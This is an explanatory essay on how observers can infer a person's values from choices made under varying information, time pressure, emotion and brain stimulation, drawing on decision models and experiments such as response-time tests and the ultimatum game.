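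### When the wording is itself information

Experimenters sometimes give people information without meaning to. In a typical framing experiment, some people read that a treatment has an 80% survival rate, and others read that it has a 20% mortality rate. The first group usually rates the treatment more favourably. The two descriptions are logically equivalent, so many psychologists have treated the difference in ratings as a clear sign of irrationality.

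But psychologists have found that speakers are more likely to describe a treatment by its mortality rate when it causes more deaths than other treatments, and more likely to use a positive description for something they like. A listener who hears "20% mortality" therefore has some reason to think that the treatment is worse than average. In the experiment this conclusion is wrong, because the experimenter assigned the wording at random, but the participants don't know that.

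One experiment tested whether beliefs like these can explain an apparent inconsistency. Participants set salaries for job applicants who would work in an unfamiliar programming language. One applicant had better grades but had written only 10 programs in the language, while the other had written 70. Participants who saw both applicants offered more to the one with 70 programs. When each participant saw only one applicant, the one with 10 programs received higher offers.

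The participants who saw one applicant had little idea what number of programs was normal, and their estimates depended heavily on which applicant they had seen. The experimenters gave these estimates to new participants as background information and asked each to judge a single applicant. The same reversal appeared, so differences in belief were enough to produce it, without any change in people's values or any failure to act on them.

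Defaults can convey information too. People who favour organ donation are more likely to make it the default, so someone who keeps a default may be taking it as advice. In Goldin and Reck's example, some of the 25% of customers who followed whichever default they faced may have reasoned this way. An observer who assumes that the default gave them no information would mistake a reasonable response for a bias.

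This explanation doesn't cover every odd effect. The chocolate buyer knew the $88 came from her own social security number, so it gave her no reason to think the chocolates were worth more. The psychologists who defend such inferences agree that some effects of context may have no rational explanation. An observer has to find out what each person inferred, which is difficult because people may not notice their own inferences.

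### What a simulated brain could check

If the doctor had a simulation of the patient's brain and could find the variable that carries her belief about the risk, he could test the exclusion restriction in two ways. He could set the belief to 1% without showing her the leaflet. If she still refuses the drug, but accepts it after reading the leaflet, the leaflet must have done something besides change that belief. He could also show her the leaflet while holding the belief at its original value. If she now accepts, something other than a change in that belief persuaded her.

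The same method would work for framing. An observer could show her the words "20% mortality" while holding fixed what she believes about other treatments and about the speaker's opinion. If the wording no longer affects her choice, it had done so by changing those beliefs. If it still does, those beliefs can't be the whole explanation. The observer could also hold fixed her guess about what the experimenter wants. For the aspirin buyer, a simulation that included the rest of her body could show whether believing in Bayer reduces her pain.

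These tests depend on labelling the variables correctly, which a simulation can't do by itself. Sometimes neither "belief" nor "value" may fit well. For example, a single pattern of activity might represent both what relief would be like and how much she wants it, and the moving story would then change both.

The doctor also could not learn from a simulation how much attention a risk deserves. Suppose the patient accepts the drug after reading the statistics but refuses it after also seeing a photograph of the side effect. The doctor could trace exactly how the photograph made the side effect more prominent in her thinking and led her to refuse. He would still have to decide whether she had been underestimating how bad the side effect would be or the photograph had frightened her out of a sensible choice. Philosophers who define a person's good as what she would want if fully informed face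 the same decision, because they have to say whether being fully informed includes seeing the photograph.

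## Removing time pressure

Someone who knows all the relevant facts may still lack the time to weigh them. Suppose the chocolate buyer can buy the box for $18 or keep her money. She keeps her money in 73% of her choices when she can take as long as she likes, but in 62% when she has only a few seconds. Time pressure may make her err more often, or it may make her care less about the money. Both explanations fit her choices, but how long she takes to choose can help distinguish them.

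### Haste or a weaker preference

Psychologists and neuroscientists often describe choices between two options with the drift-diffusion model, which treats deciding as gathering noisy evidence. A running total starts at zero, rises with evidence for the first option and falls with evidence for the second. The total changes at an average rate v, called the drift, with random noise added. The person chooses the first option if the total reaches a threshold b, and the second if it reaches −b. The model represents a strong preference as a large drift and caution as a high threshold.

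If the jitter has a standard size of 1, the probability of choosing the first option is

P(first) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv)),

as Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, explain. The mean decision time in the same model is

(b / v) × tanh(bv),

where tanh(bv) equals the probability of the first option minus the probability of the second.

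Researchers usually model time pressure as a lower threshold, meaning that a hurried person settles for less evidence. Let the first option be keeping the money:

| Account of the buyer | Threshold | Drift | Keeps her money | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.924 |
| Hurried, with the same preference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.245 |
| Hurried, with a weaker preference | 1 | 0.25 | 62% | 0.980 |

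Her choices depend only on the product of threshold and drift, so halving either one changes them in the same way. Her decision times also depend on the ratio of the two, so an observer who records both her choices and her times can work out the threshold and the drift separately. If the hurried buyer takes 0.245 on average, her preference for keeping the money is as strong as before.

This inference depends on the model, and in particular on the assumption that the clock doesn't change her jitter. Doubling the threshold, the drift and the jitter together changes neither her choices nor her times. The second row therefore fits the same data as an account in which her threshold stays at 1 and the clock doubles both her drift and her jitter. On that account, she cares more about the money when hurried but thinks more erratically.

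Response times also include the time people take to read the options and press a button. If the buyer in the second row spends 0.735 on reading and pressing, her total is 0.98, and an observer who counts all of it as decision time will wrongly conclude that her preference has weakened.

Some researchers build the effect of time pressure into their model. *Time-evolving psychological processes over repeated decisions* (2019) uses a related model and assumes that asking people to be accurate changes only their thresholds. This is an exclusion restriction, like the assumption that a leaflet changes only a patient's beliefs. *Predicting human cooperation* (2024) instead leaves the thresholds unchanged and stops the process at a deadline, when the person chooses the option whose threshold is nearer.

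### Preferences from choices and response times

Some of this reasoning holds without the drift-diffusion model. Suppose the buyer's liking for the box varies from day to day. On six days in ten, buying it is worth 1 more to her than keeping her money, and on the other four it is worth 3 less. She usually buys it, but on average keeping the money is worth 0.6 more to her. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that unless we assume something about how a person's valuations vary, how often she chooses each option never reveals which one she values more on average.

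Response times help show how strongly a person prefers an option, because people usually decide faster when one option seems much better than the other. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), people infer the strength of others' preferences from response times in settings such as bargaining. The buyer should be quick to keep her money and slow to buy the box, which would suggest to an observer that she likes the box only slightly, even though she buys it often.

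Alós-Ferrer and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. Let p be the probability that someone chooses x over y. Of the occasions when she chooses x, let Fx(t) be the share on which she has decided by time t, and define Fy(t) in the same way for y. If

p × Fx(t) ≥ (1 − p) × Fy(t) at every time t,

then x is worth at least as much to her as y on average. In other words, whenever we stop the clock, she must be at least as likely to have chosen x as y by then. The theorem has three main conditions:

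- On each occasion, she chooses the option that is worth more to her at that moment.
- The larger the difference in worth, the faster she decides, and this relationship is the same whichever option she favours.
- Her preference is the average of her varying valuations.

The observer doesn't need to know how much faster a person decides when the difference is larger. The test is inconclusive for the buyer with changeable tastes, because her earliest decisions are all to keep her money, but in the end she buys more often than not. An inconclusive result is better than the wrong answer an observer would get by counting her choices.

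Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also prove that if a drift-diffusion process with an unbiased start produces someone's choices, the test always picks the option the drift favours. The test is therefore useful whether or not an observer trusts the model.

The first condition rules out sign reversal by assumption. The third is closer to a value judgement, because an average weights each mood by how often it occurs. If the buyer is tired most evenings, the average will mostly reflect her valuations when tired.

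When two ways of presenting a choice lead to opposite decisions, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest that the test might show which presentation brings out the person's true preference. That can work if she passes the test under only one of them. But suppose a drift-diffusion process produces both her calm and her hurried choices, with drift towards keeping the money when she is calm and towards buying the box when she is hurried. The test then gives clear but conflicting results in the two conditions. The observer learns that hurry does more than add random errors, but still can't tell which result reflects her true preference.

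The same method can reveal the average preference of a group. Suppose everyone has a threshold of 1. For 70% of people the drift is 0.6 towards A, and for the other 30% it is 2 towards B. About 54% of their choices will be for A, although the average drift is 0.18 towards B. Echenique and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the average drift from response times, even if each person is anonymous and chooses only once. They assume that everyone has the same threshold. If B's supporters chose quickly only because they were less cautious, and so had a lower threshold, an observer who made that assumption would overestimate how strongly they prefer B.

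### Are hurried people more generous?

In 2012, Rand, Greene and Nowak reported that people gave more to a common fund when they had to decide quickly. They argued that cooperation usually benefits people in daily life, so people learn to cooperate by default and become selfish only when they reflect. If this is right, time pressure reveals a generous impulse that deliberation suppresses.

Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated one of these experiments in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people. Each player in a group of four received $4, or a similar sum in local currency, and chose how much to put into a fund. The experimenters doubled the fund and split it equally among the four. Each player got back only half of their own contribution, so each earned most by giving nothing, but everyone did better if all four gave everything than if nobody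 gave. Some players had to decide within 10 seconds, and the rest had to wait at least 10 seconds.

The original experiment counted only people who obeyed the time limits. When Bouwmeester and colleagues did the same in their replication, hurried players gave 10.4 percentage points more of their money than the others, compared with 15.3 points in the original. When they counted everyone, hurried players gave 0.4 points less than the others.

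The two analyses disagree because 66% of the hurried group missed the deadline, while only 7.5% of the other group failed to wait. Suppose time pressure doesn't change how much anyone gives, but half of all people are naturally quick and give 60%, while the other half are slow and give 40%. If only the quick people meet the deadline, excluding those who missed it leaves a hurried group that gives 60% on average. Everyone can wait 10 seconds, so the other group loses nobody and gives 50% on average. The exclusions alone produce the ten-point difference.

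Counting everyone avoids this error but may understate the effect of hurrying, because most of the "hurried" group took longer than 10 seconds. A later experiment, in *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, largely solved this problem, with about 94% of its hurried group meeting the deadline. They took 6 seconds on average, compared with 28 for people who had to wait. The hurried group contributed 6.31 of their 10 tokens and the others 6.43, a difference that chance could easily explain.

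Rand's 2016 meta-analysis of 51 studies, however, found that people who relied on intuition cooperated more in games where selfishness always earns a player more, though the results varied widely and the studies induced intuition in several ways. *Is intuition really cooperative?* also reports more cooperation under time pressure, but notes that 12 of the meta-analysis's 27 studies of time limits came from groups unaffiliated with Rand's, and that none of those 12 found a positive effect. Time limits probably have little effect on generosity in these games, though people can do a good deal of thinking in 6 seconds. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* similarly notes that the faster choices in some experiments may still be deliberate.

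Rand and colleagues had also found that people who chose to answer quickly gave more. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, argue that this doesn't show generosity is intuitive, because people also answer quickly when they have a strong preference. They had 175 people play a similar game with three rates of return. When each unit contributed gave every player 0.3 units, the quicker half gave 14% of their money and the slower half gave 38%. When it gave every player 0.9 units, the quicker half gave 70% and the slower half 58%. The experimenters could make either generosity or selfishness look intuitive by changing the rate of return.

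Krajbich and colleagues say that their results do not directly address experiments that impose time pressure. But the drift-diffusion model raises a similar problem for those experiments. If time pressure lowers the threshold, choices move towards an even split. Suppose the buyer were choosing between keeping $18 and giving it away, and she kept it 73% of the time when unhurried. Halving her threshold would raise her rate of giving from 27% to 38% with no change in drift and no need for a generous instinct. If she usually gave the money away, the same pressure would make her look more selfish. Even a large, reliable effect of time pressure on generosity would therefore be weak evidence about what people value.

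### What the drift measures

So far the drift has represented the strength of a preference. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) sets the drift equal to the difference in reward between two options. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume only that the drift points towards the better option, and they note that researchers have no agreed rule for converting utility differences into drifts.

The drift may also depend on attention. *The Games We Play* reports that time pressure changed which information people looked for first. In a dictator game, where one person divides some money and the other has no say, hurried people gave more priority to their own payoffs. In an ultimatum game, where the other person can reject the offer, they gave more priority to the other person's payoffs. Hurried people were also more likely to choose before looking at both people's payoffs.

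If the buyer's drift falls from 0.5 to 0.25 when she is hurried, she may care half as much about her money, or she may be overlooking the price. Response times can show that the drift fell but not why. An observer could track her eyes or, in a simulation, hold her attention fixed while changing the deadline. If the drift stays at 0.5 when her attention is fixed, time pressure had been changing what she noticed.

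Habit can enter the model as a head start. Suppose the buyer always buys chocolates in this shop, so that her running total begins at a distance h from zero in the direction of buying. The probability that she keeps her money becomes

(1 − e^(−2v(b − h))) / (1 − e^(−4vb)).

With a drift of 0.5 towards keeping her money and a habit that gives buying a head start of 0.3, she keeps the money 58% of the time when her threshold is 1. When time pressure halves the threshold, she keeps it only 29% of the time. The evidence favours keeping the money in both cases, but under pressure she usually reaches the buying threshold before the evidence can overcome her habit.

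The test from *Time Will Tell* gives the wrong answer here. When she is hurried, she is more likely to have bought the box than to have kept the money by any given moment, so the test implies that she prefers the box. The test is inconclusive for her unhurried decisions, because buying is ahead early on and keeping the money is ahead in the end. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulsive tendencies make response times harder to interpret. A head start violates their second condition, since she can now buy quickly without liking the box much.

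This is a fairly good argument for removing time pressure if the habit is a poor guide to what she wants. But she may have formed the habit by buying many boxes and enjoying them. The head start would then contain useful information about her tastes, and that information would have less influence on an unhurried choice.

### Are slower choices better evidence?

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical "smart" pantry that learns what to order from what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos, so she keeps only a few small bags at home. The pantry detects how quickly they run out and orders larger ones. It has predicted her behaviour correctly, but the larger bags make her life worse.

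They also discuss an audit of Facebook. Its news feed, which learns from users' clicks, ranked posts by users' friends of another race or religion lower than posts by their other friends, even after the auditors adjusted for users' interest in the posts. Yet users said in a survey that they valued both equally. The auditors found no such pattern in Facebook's friend suggestions, which people use more deliberately. In a laboratory version of the task, time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

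These findings suggest that the quick clicks express a preference people would reject on reflection. However, people also deliberate when they answer a survey, and some users may have been reluctant to admit that they preferred their own group. That would make survey answers agree with slow choices even if the quick clicks were a better guide to what users value.

Kleinberg and colleagues say in a footnote that by "preferences" they mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously. That definition almost guarantees that slower choices are better evidence of preferences. It may be reasonable, but it rests on an assumption about which conditions are ideal, and response times can't confirm that assumption. Kleinberg and colleagues also say that when people have had plenty of practice in a predictable setting, their automatic responses can be much better than deliberate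 ones.

Suppose a woman has bought cheese at the same stall for twenty years. She points to one without thinking and enjoys it that evening. The next week, the stallholder asks her to take five minutes and explain her choice. She looks for reasons that are easy to put into words, settles on price and fat content, and takes home a cheese she enjoys much less. By deliberating, she has replaced a well-trained judgement with considerations that matter less to her. We can call the second choice worse only because we are judging by her enjoyment. Someone who thinks she really wants to eat less fat would call it better.

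Even when questions have correct answers, taking longer doesn't always help much. The Cognitive Reflection Test has three short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. *Slower is not always better* (Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues, 2017) found only a weak correlation between response time and accuracy among 391 people who took it.

Having plenty of time to decide is also different from taking a long time to decide. In the drift-diffusion model with fixed thresholds, giving a person more time lets her wait for more evidence, which makes her choices more accurate. But among choices she makes under the same deadline, the slow ones may be less reliable. The longer she remains undecided, the more reason she has to think that the options are nearly equal and that further thought isn't worth the effort, so her threshold may fall. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) shows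 that when the threshold falls over time, earlier decisions are better than later ones.

*Time Will Tell* similarly shows that, under its theorem's conditions, someone prefers x if she chooses it at least half the time and is consistently slower when she chooses y. Her slow choices of y are then mistakes. An observer who gave the chocolate buyer an afternoon to decide and trusted the decisions she spent longest on could be relying on her least informative choices.

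## Altering emotions and stimulating the brain

Researchers have fairly good models of how deadlines affect decisions, but no comparable models for anger, fear or grief. An emotion can affect a choice in at least three ways, and each gives an observer a different reason to trust or distrust the choice as evidence of what the person values.

- It can distort the choice. A man reads an insulting email from his manager, writes a furious letter of resignation and sends it. He likes his job, and an hour later he would give a month's pay to have the letter back.
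- It can convey something. A skier at the top of a slope feels afraid and turns back. She has noticed, without putting it into words, that the snow sounds hollow, which is a sign that it may slide.
- It can be part of the valuing itself. A widower turns down a generous offer for the house he shared with his wife, because he is grieving for her and can't bear to leave it.

Suppose each of them takes a drug that removes the emotion and does nothing else. The man deletes the letter, the skier sets off down the slope and the widower sells. In all three cases, the evidence is one choice made with the emotion and another made without it. Yet most people would trust the man's calm choice and the skier's frightened one, and would disagree about the widower. Perhaps grief is stopping him from seeing that he would be happier elsewhere. Or perhaps grieving is part of how he cares about her, and the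 drug removes some of what he values along with the pain.

An experimenter could test the skier's case further by giving her the drug and then telling her that the snow sounds hollow. If she turns back, her fear had taken the place of a belief. There may be no comparable fact to tell the widower.

These roles don't belong to particular emotions. Anger can alert someone that a shopkeeper is cheating her, and fear keeps some people off planes they know are safe. An observer therefore can't rely on a rule such as "remove anger but leave fear".

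### Predicting choices in another state

When a person's calm and emotional choices conflict, we often ask her when she is calm which one she really wants. This assumes that people in one state understand the other. The economist George Loewenstein and others have found that they often don't, a failure known as the hot-cold empathy gap. *The Heat of the Moment* (Ariely and Loewenstein, 2006) describes several examples. In one, heroin users who had just received a dose of a substitute drug valued an extra dose, to be given a week later, about half as highly as users still waiting for theirs.

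People make similar errors about each other. *We don't project our visceral states* (2012) reports that people standing outside in winter overestimated how much the cold bothered others, and that people who had eaten salty snacks without water made the same error about thirst. Both effects disappeared when the others held opposing political views.

Ariely and Loewenstein's own experiment had 35 participants, all male students. In the aroused condition, they masturbated while looking at erotic pictures, and could answer questions only when they rated their arousal at 75% or more. Twenty-four of them answered the same questions in both states, at least a day apart, on a scale from 0 (no) to 100 (yes). Here are four of the average answers:

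| Question | Calm | Aroused |
|---|---|---|
| Would you always use a condom with a new partner whose sexual history you didn't know? | 88 | 69 |
| Would you tell a woman you loved her to increase the chance of sex? | 30 | 51 |
| Would you keep trying to have sex after your date says no? | 20 | 45 |
| Can a woman still get pregnant if you withdraw? | 92 | 92 |

Arousal changed what the men said they would do but not their answer about the risk of pregnancy. A change in beliefs therefore doesn't seem to explain the result, although Ariely and Loewenstein cite other studies in which sexual motivation distorted judgements of risk.

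Ariely and Loewenstein infer from the difference between the calm and aroused answers that the men mispredicted how arousal would affect them, since a calm man who knew its effect could have allowed for it. Recent experience of arousal didn't seem to help. Twelve of the men answered when calm, then aroused, then calm again, and their two sets of calm answers were statistically indistinguishable. But nobody observed what the men went on to do. Ariely and Loewenstein suspect that the aroused answers better predict how the men would behave when aroused, but acknowledge that their data can't show this.

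Imhoff and Schmidt suggest in *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal* that the aroused men may simply have clicked carelessly while handling pictures, a keypad and an arousal meter, which would pull their answers towards the middle of the scale. On the questions where arousal should have raised the answers, the calm men averaged 36 and the aroused men 53, close to the midpoint.

To test this, Imhoff and Schmidt played erotic or neutral stories to 84 students, then ran a second experiment with 86 more, with women in both. They asked about sexual behaviour and also about non-sexual behaviour that people tend to avoid for fear of disapproval. Careless answering should have raised both kinds of answer, but only the sexual ones rose. But this analysis leaves out 16 people in the first experiment and 19 in the second whose reported arousal didn't match their group. With everyone included, the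 effect on sexual answers remains significant in the first experiment but not in the second.

*Love on the Brain*, a thesis with 91 male and female participants, found a smaller effect than the original experiment. Crosby et al. (2021) cite other studies in which aroused people were less inclined to use condoms. Arousal probably changes what people say about sex, though less than the original experiment suggested. But these replications relied on stated intentions, so they don't show whether calm people mispredict their own behaviour.

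Arousal has weaker effects on decisions that aren't about sex. *Arousal and Economic Decision Making* (2016) found that arousing images had a negligible effect on impatience, risk-taking with losses and the choice of snacks. They had modest effects on risk-taking with gains and on anchoring, the bias that may have affected the chocolate buyer.

The empathy gap weakens the case for deferring to calm judgement, since a calm person may be judging a state she doesn't understand. But people in a hot state have the same trouble understanding calm states. For example, hungry people expect to enjoy spaghetti for breakfast more than people who have just eaten do. A person's judgement afterwards isn't neutral either. *Visceral Drives in Retrospect* reports that tired people attributed past behaviour, including their own, mainly to states such as tiredness, while rested people attributed it mainly to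 other causes.

The man's calm answer about a date who says no is morally better. That is an excellent reason to want him to act on it, and part of why it is tempting to treat it as his real view, but it is weak evidence about what he values, because people can value bad things.

### Accepting an unfair offer

Experimenters can also intervene on the brain directly. In *Diminishing Reciprocal Fairness by Disrupting the Right Prefrontal Cortex*, Knoch, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (2006) used the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split 20 Swiss francs, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The experiment's 52 responders, all young men according to Scientific American, received offers of 10, 8, 6 or 4 francs. Each played ten games in which a person chose the offer and ten in which a computer did.

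Before the games, Knoch and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain that researchers associate with self-control. Fifteen minutes of slow pulses suppresses a region's activity for several minutes afterwards. One group of men received the pulses on the right side, another received them on the left, and a third received sham stimulation.

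| Group | Men | Share of 4-franc offers from people that they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Right side disrupted | 19 | 44.7% |
| Left side disrupted | 17 | 14.7% |
| Sham | 16 | 9.3% |

All three groups rated the 4-franc offer as very unfair, with no significant differences between them. The groups are small, and the difference in acceptance between right and left is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

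Seven of the 19 men in the right-side group accepted every unfair offer, and nobody in the other groups did. If each man counts equally, the remaining twelve accepted only about one 4-franc offer in eight, not much more than the sham group. The stimulation may have completely changed how some men responded and hardly affected others, a difference the averages conceal. The seven men's consistency also makes it unlikely that the stimulation just made choices more random.

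Knoch and colleagues conclude that the right side of this region restrains selfish impulses. On their account, the men still wanted to act fairly but were less able to resist the money. But the result would also follow if the region normally lets a sense of unfairness influence behaviour, and the pulses blocked that influence. The men would then have recognised the unfairness without feeling any urge to punish it. *Functions of the right DLPFC and right TPJ in proposers and responders* (Speitel, Traut-Mattausch and Jonas, 2019) investigates a similar possibility, that the region integrates fairness norms into decisions.

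An example with invented numbers shows how both accounts fit. Suppose a man's attraction to 4 francs has a strength of 4, self-control normally reduces it by 2, and unfairness pushes him with a strength of 3 to reject the offer.

| Account | Pull of the money | Push to reject | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stimulation | 4 − 2 = 2 | 3 | Reject |
| Self-control removed | 4 | 3 | Accept |
| Fairness motive blocked | 2 | 0 | Accept |

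An experimenter could separate these mechanisms by applying the same pulses and changing the game. In one version, the responder would keep his 4 francs whatever he decides, and rejecting the offer would only cancel the proposer's share. Since he no longer has to give up money to reject the offer, a man who has lost his self-control should still reject it, while a man whose fairness motive is blocked would have no reason to. The experimenter could also offer a choice between a small sum now and a larger one later, which involves no unfairness. Losing self-control should make the man less patient, while blocking his fairness motive should make no difference.

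In the games with a computer, the men accepted 67% of the 4-franc offers on average, and disrupting the right side had no significant effect. Knoch and colleagues explain that nobody is to blame for a computer's offer, so fairness gives the men little reason for self-control. But the men still rejected a third of these offers, so acceptance had room to rise. If the pulses had released an appetite for money, it should have risen. That it didn't hints that the pulses blocked the wish to punish instead, though with groups this small, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

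The men's response times support the same conclusion. After right-side disruption, they accepted unfair offers almost as quickly as fair ones. Someone who still felt a strong push to reject should have taken longer to accept, though Knoch and colleagues interpret the speed as weaker resistance to temptation.

### Impatience and serotonin

In 2010, Bernd Figner and colleagues ran something close to the test of patience, using the same kind of magnetic stimulation on the lateral prefrontal cortex while people chose between smaller sums of money sooner and larger sums later. Disrupting the left side, but not the right, made people choose immediate money more often. This counts against the idea that Knoch's right-side pulses removed self-control in general, though they may have removed a kind that applies only to some temptations.

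In an experiment reported in 2013, Christian Ruff and colleagues suppressed the right lateral prefrontal cortex with a weak electric current. People then shared less money if the other player could punish them, but more if nobody could. If the region simply restrained selfishness, suppressing it should not have had opposite effects in the two cases. The evidence therefore slightly favours the view that suppressing the region blocks a fairness motive, or that the region has some more complicated role.

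Figner and colleagues also found that left-side disruption made no difference when both sums were delayed, and that it didn't change how attractive people said the sums were. They conclude that the disruption weakened people's ability to act on their valuations. A competing explanation is that people value options differently when they rate them than when they choose between them, and that the pulses affected only the valuations used in choosing. Even if self-control did fail, someone has to decide whether a taste for immediate money is a lapse or a preference, as with the impatient Iowa farmers.

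Drugs can alter judgements as well as choices. Also in 2010, Molly Crockett and colleagues gave volunteers a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on the brain chemical serotonin. On other days, they took a placebo or atomoxetine, a drug that acts mainly on a different chemical. The volunteers judged moral dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save five, and played the ultimatum game. After taking citalopram, they were more likely to say it was wrong to harm someone, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. They were also less likely to reject unfair offers in the game. Both effects were stronger in people who scored high on empathy.

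Crockett and colleagues think that citalopram made people more averse to harming others. Rejecting an offer takes money from the proposer, so this would also explain why people on the drug rejected fewer unfair offers in the ultimatum game. The drug might instead have made them less angry at unfairness. It is also uncertain how a single dose affects serotonin across the brain, because the brain partly compensates for it. There are at least three explanations for why someone might accept an unfair offer after an intervention: she can't resist the money, she no longer feels moved to punish, or she minds hurting the proposer more.

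In Knoch's experiment, the men's ratings didn't change, so it was natural to judge their choices against those ratings and conclude that the choices had gone wrong. Crockett's experiment shows that an intervention can change moral judgements too. An observer who infers a person's values from her moral judgements would then have to decide whether her judgement with or without the drug reflects her values.

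### Do any neurons carry value?

If part of the brain represented how much a person wants something, an experimenter could change that representation directly. The leading candidate is the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes. *The utility of goods or actions?* (Petracca 2022) describes the 2006 experiment that prompted much of the interest in this region. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded single neurons while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of juice A and two drops of juice B, a drop of A is worth twice as much to it as a drop of B. The firing of some neurons tracked the value of an offer on this scale, wherever the offer appeared and whatever movement the monkey had to make to get it. Other neurons tracked which juice the monkey chose, or the value of its choice.

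These neurons might only reflect a decision that happens elsewhere. To test this, Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues (2020) stimulated the region with electrodes. A strong current made the monkeys' choices more erratic, while a weak one shifted them in a predictable direction. The neurons adapt to the range of values on offer, so the same extra firing should represent more value for a juice whose offers vary more widely. The weak current did shift choices toward that juice. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* describes a later experiment in which stimulation disrupted the comparison between offers without altering their values.

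In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv doubt that any brain region represents value by default. They use "value" to mean a single number for each good, on a scale that covers food, money and everything else. They agree that the brain can probably calculate such numbers when it has to, but argue that it mostly chooses without them.

An animal could instead learn what to do without learning what anything is worth. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, and the animal strengthens any action that turns out better than expected. It may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It now always picks one of the best actions, but the strengths don't show that the third and fourth actions are equally good or that the second is better than the first.

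Hayden and Niv cite an experiment in which people seemed to learn this way. Participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. When they later chose between the less rewarding option and the less punishing one, they tended to pick the less punishing one, even though it was worth less. They had learned to choose it because it had been the better of its pair.

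It is also unclear whether the recordings show values or preferences. In an early study, neurons responded weakly to a juice when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse, which looks more like a preference than a value. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues found many neurons that encode the difference in value between two options (*Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, 2019). But Petracca describes recordings by Padoa-Schioppa and Assad in which the signal for one option did not depend on the others.

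Stimulation shows that activity in the region affects choices, so the signals aren't just a by-product. But it doesn't prove that the current raised a value. The current might have drawn the monkey's attention to one juice, or strengthened a learned tendency to pick it, though neither explains the effect of the range of offers as neatly as a raised value does.

Hayden and Niv propose stricter tests of whether neurons represent value. Such neurons should respond to two offers of 0.1 ml together as they do to a single offer of 0.2 ml, but Hayden and Niv know of no experiment that has tested this. The neurons' response to a good also shouldn't change when an experimenter alters the preference for it without changing what it is worth, for example by showing the good repeatedly. Hayden and Niv report that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex does change in such cases.

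Even a perfect recording of neurons would leave what has been called the neuroeconomic relativity problem. If some neurons always fire in line with the preferences a monkey shows in its choices, their firing can't reveal a case in which the monkey chooses against its values. If their firing sometimes departs from those preferences, we need a reason to think that the firing reflects the monkey's values and the choice doesn't, and we have no independent measure of value to check either against.

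Other brain signals depend on both what a person values and what she believes. In *Neurally Revealed Preference and Beliefs over Resolving Uncertainty*, Bucher, Yan and colleagues use a signal that reflects the gap between the reward a person gets and the one she expected. A large signal could mean that she values the prize highly or that she didn't expect to win it. To separate the two, they compare lotteries with identical prizes, so that differences in the signal reflect only her beliefs about winning.

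Bernheim (2008), in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, asks what evidence from the brain can add to evidence from choices. Let x be the conditions that economists observe, such as prices, and ω everything else that affects a person's choice y, so that y = f(x, ω). Neuroscientists split this into two steps:

z = Z(x, ω) and y = Y(z, x, ω),

where z is her brain activity. Sceptical economists reply that they only want to know how x affects y. If two theories of the brain disagree about that, choices can reveal which is right, and if they agree, an economist has no need to decide between them. Bernheim shares many of the sceptics' concerns, but he thinks that data from the brain could help when the choices economists need are unavailable. He also asks neuroscientists to name specific economic questions that their work could answer.

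Knoch's experiment partly supports the sceptics, because observing more choices under the same stimulation could distinguish the two explanations. They predict the same choices in the original game but different choices in the game where rejecting is free. But the sceptics want only to predict choices, and predicting choices isn't enough to find out what someone values.

### Which state speaks for the person

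Two observers could disagree about what the men value, and each could keep his view whichever way the pulses worked. If further experiments established that the pulses removed the men's self-control, one observer could conclude that the men wanted to reject unfair offers and that the pulses stopped them. The other could reply that their restraint was only social training and that the pulses revealed what they had wanted all along. If the experiments instead established that the pulses blocked the fairness motive, the first could say that the men lost something they cared about, and the second could say that they were free of spite for a few minutes.

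Knowing how a mental state was produced can still undermine some reasons for trusting it. If a drug in the skier's coffee caused her fear, and not the snow, nobody should treat the fear as a warning. If citalopram works only by making people less angry, its effect on their choices in the ultimatum game is no evidence that they care more about the proposer. But such knowledge helps only when someone has already said why the state deserved trust.

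We would still need such a reason even if we found neurons that carry value. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes orbitofrontal neurons that respond to a smell associated with a particular juice, and respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of it. This change is no problem in the case of juice, because the animal isn't mistaken to want less after drinking. But the widower can sell his house only once, and a similar signal might give it one value while he grieves and another after he takes the drug.

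The Decision Lab's *The Empathy Gap* quotes Loewenstein as writing that "in different affective states, it is almost as if we are different people". If that were literally true, the calm widower and the grieving widower would be like two owners who disagree about a sale, and learning more about either one's brain would not show whose wishes should prevail.

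## Whether choosing ideal conditions is itself a value judgement

Even a perfect model of the widower's brain would leave us with both of his choices. We could use it to work out that he keeps the house while he grieves and sells it after taking the drug, along with what he would do next year or after a good night's sleep. To learn what he values, we would still have to decide which of these choices to trust. The same difficulty arose with information, time pressure and brain stimulation, and we can set it out as an argument:

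1. A person's choices differ across conditions.
2. A causal model can show what she would choose in each condition, but not which choice counts as evidence of her values.
3. Any rule for picking the conditions that count relies on a claim about when choices reflect values.
4. That claim is normative, so observations cannot supply it.

If all four premises are true, using counterfactual evidence still requires a normative assumption, but a different one. The observer once had to assume that a number on a form doesn't change what chocolates are worth, and now has to assume that the bid to trust is the one the buyer would make without the number.

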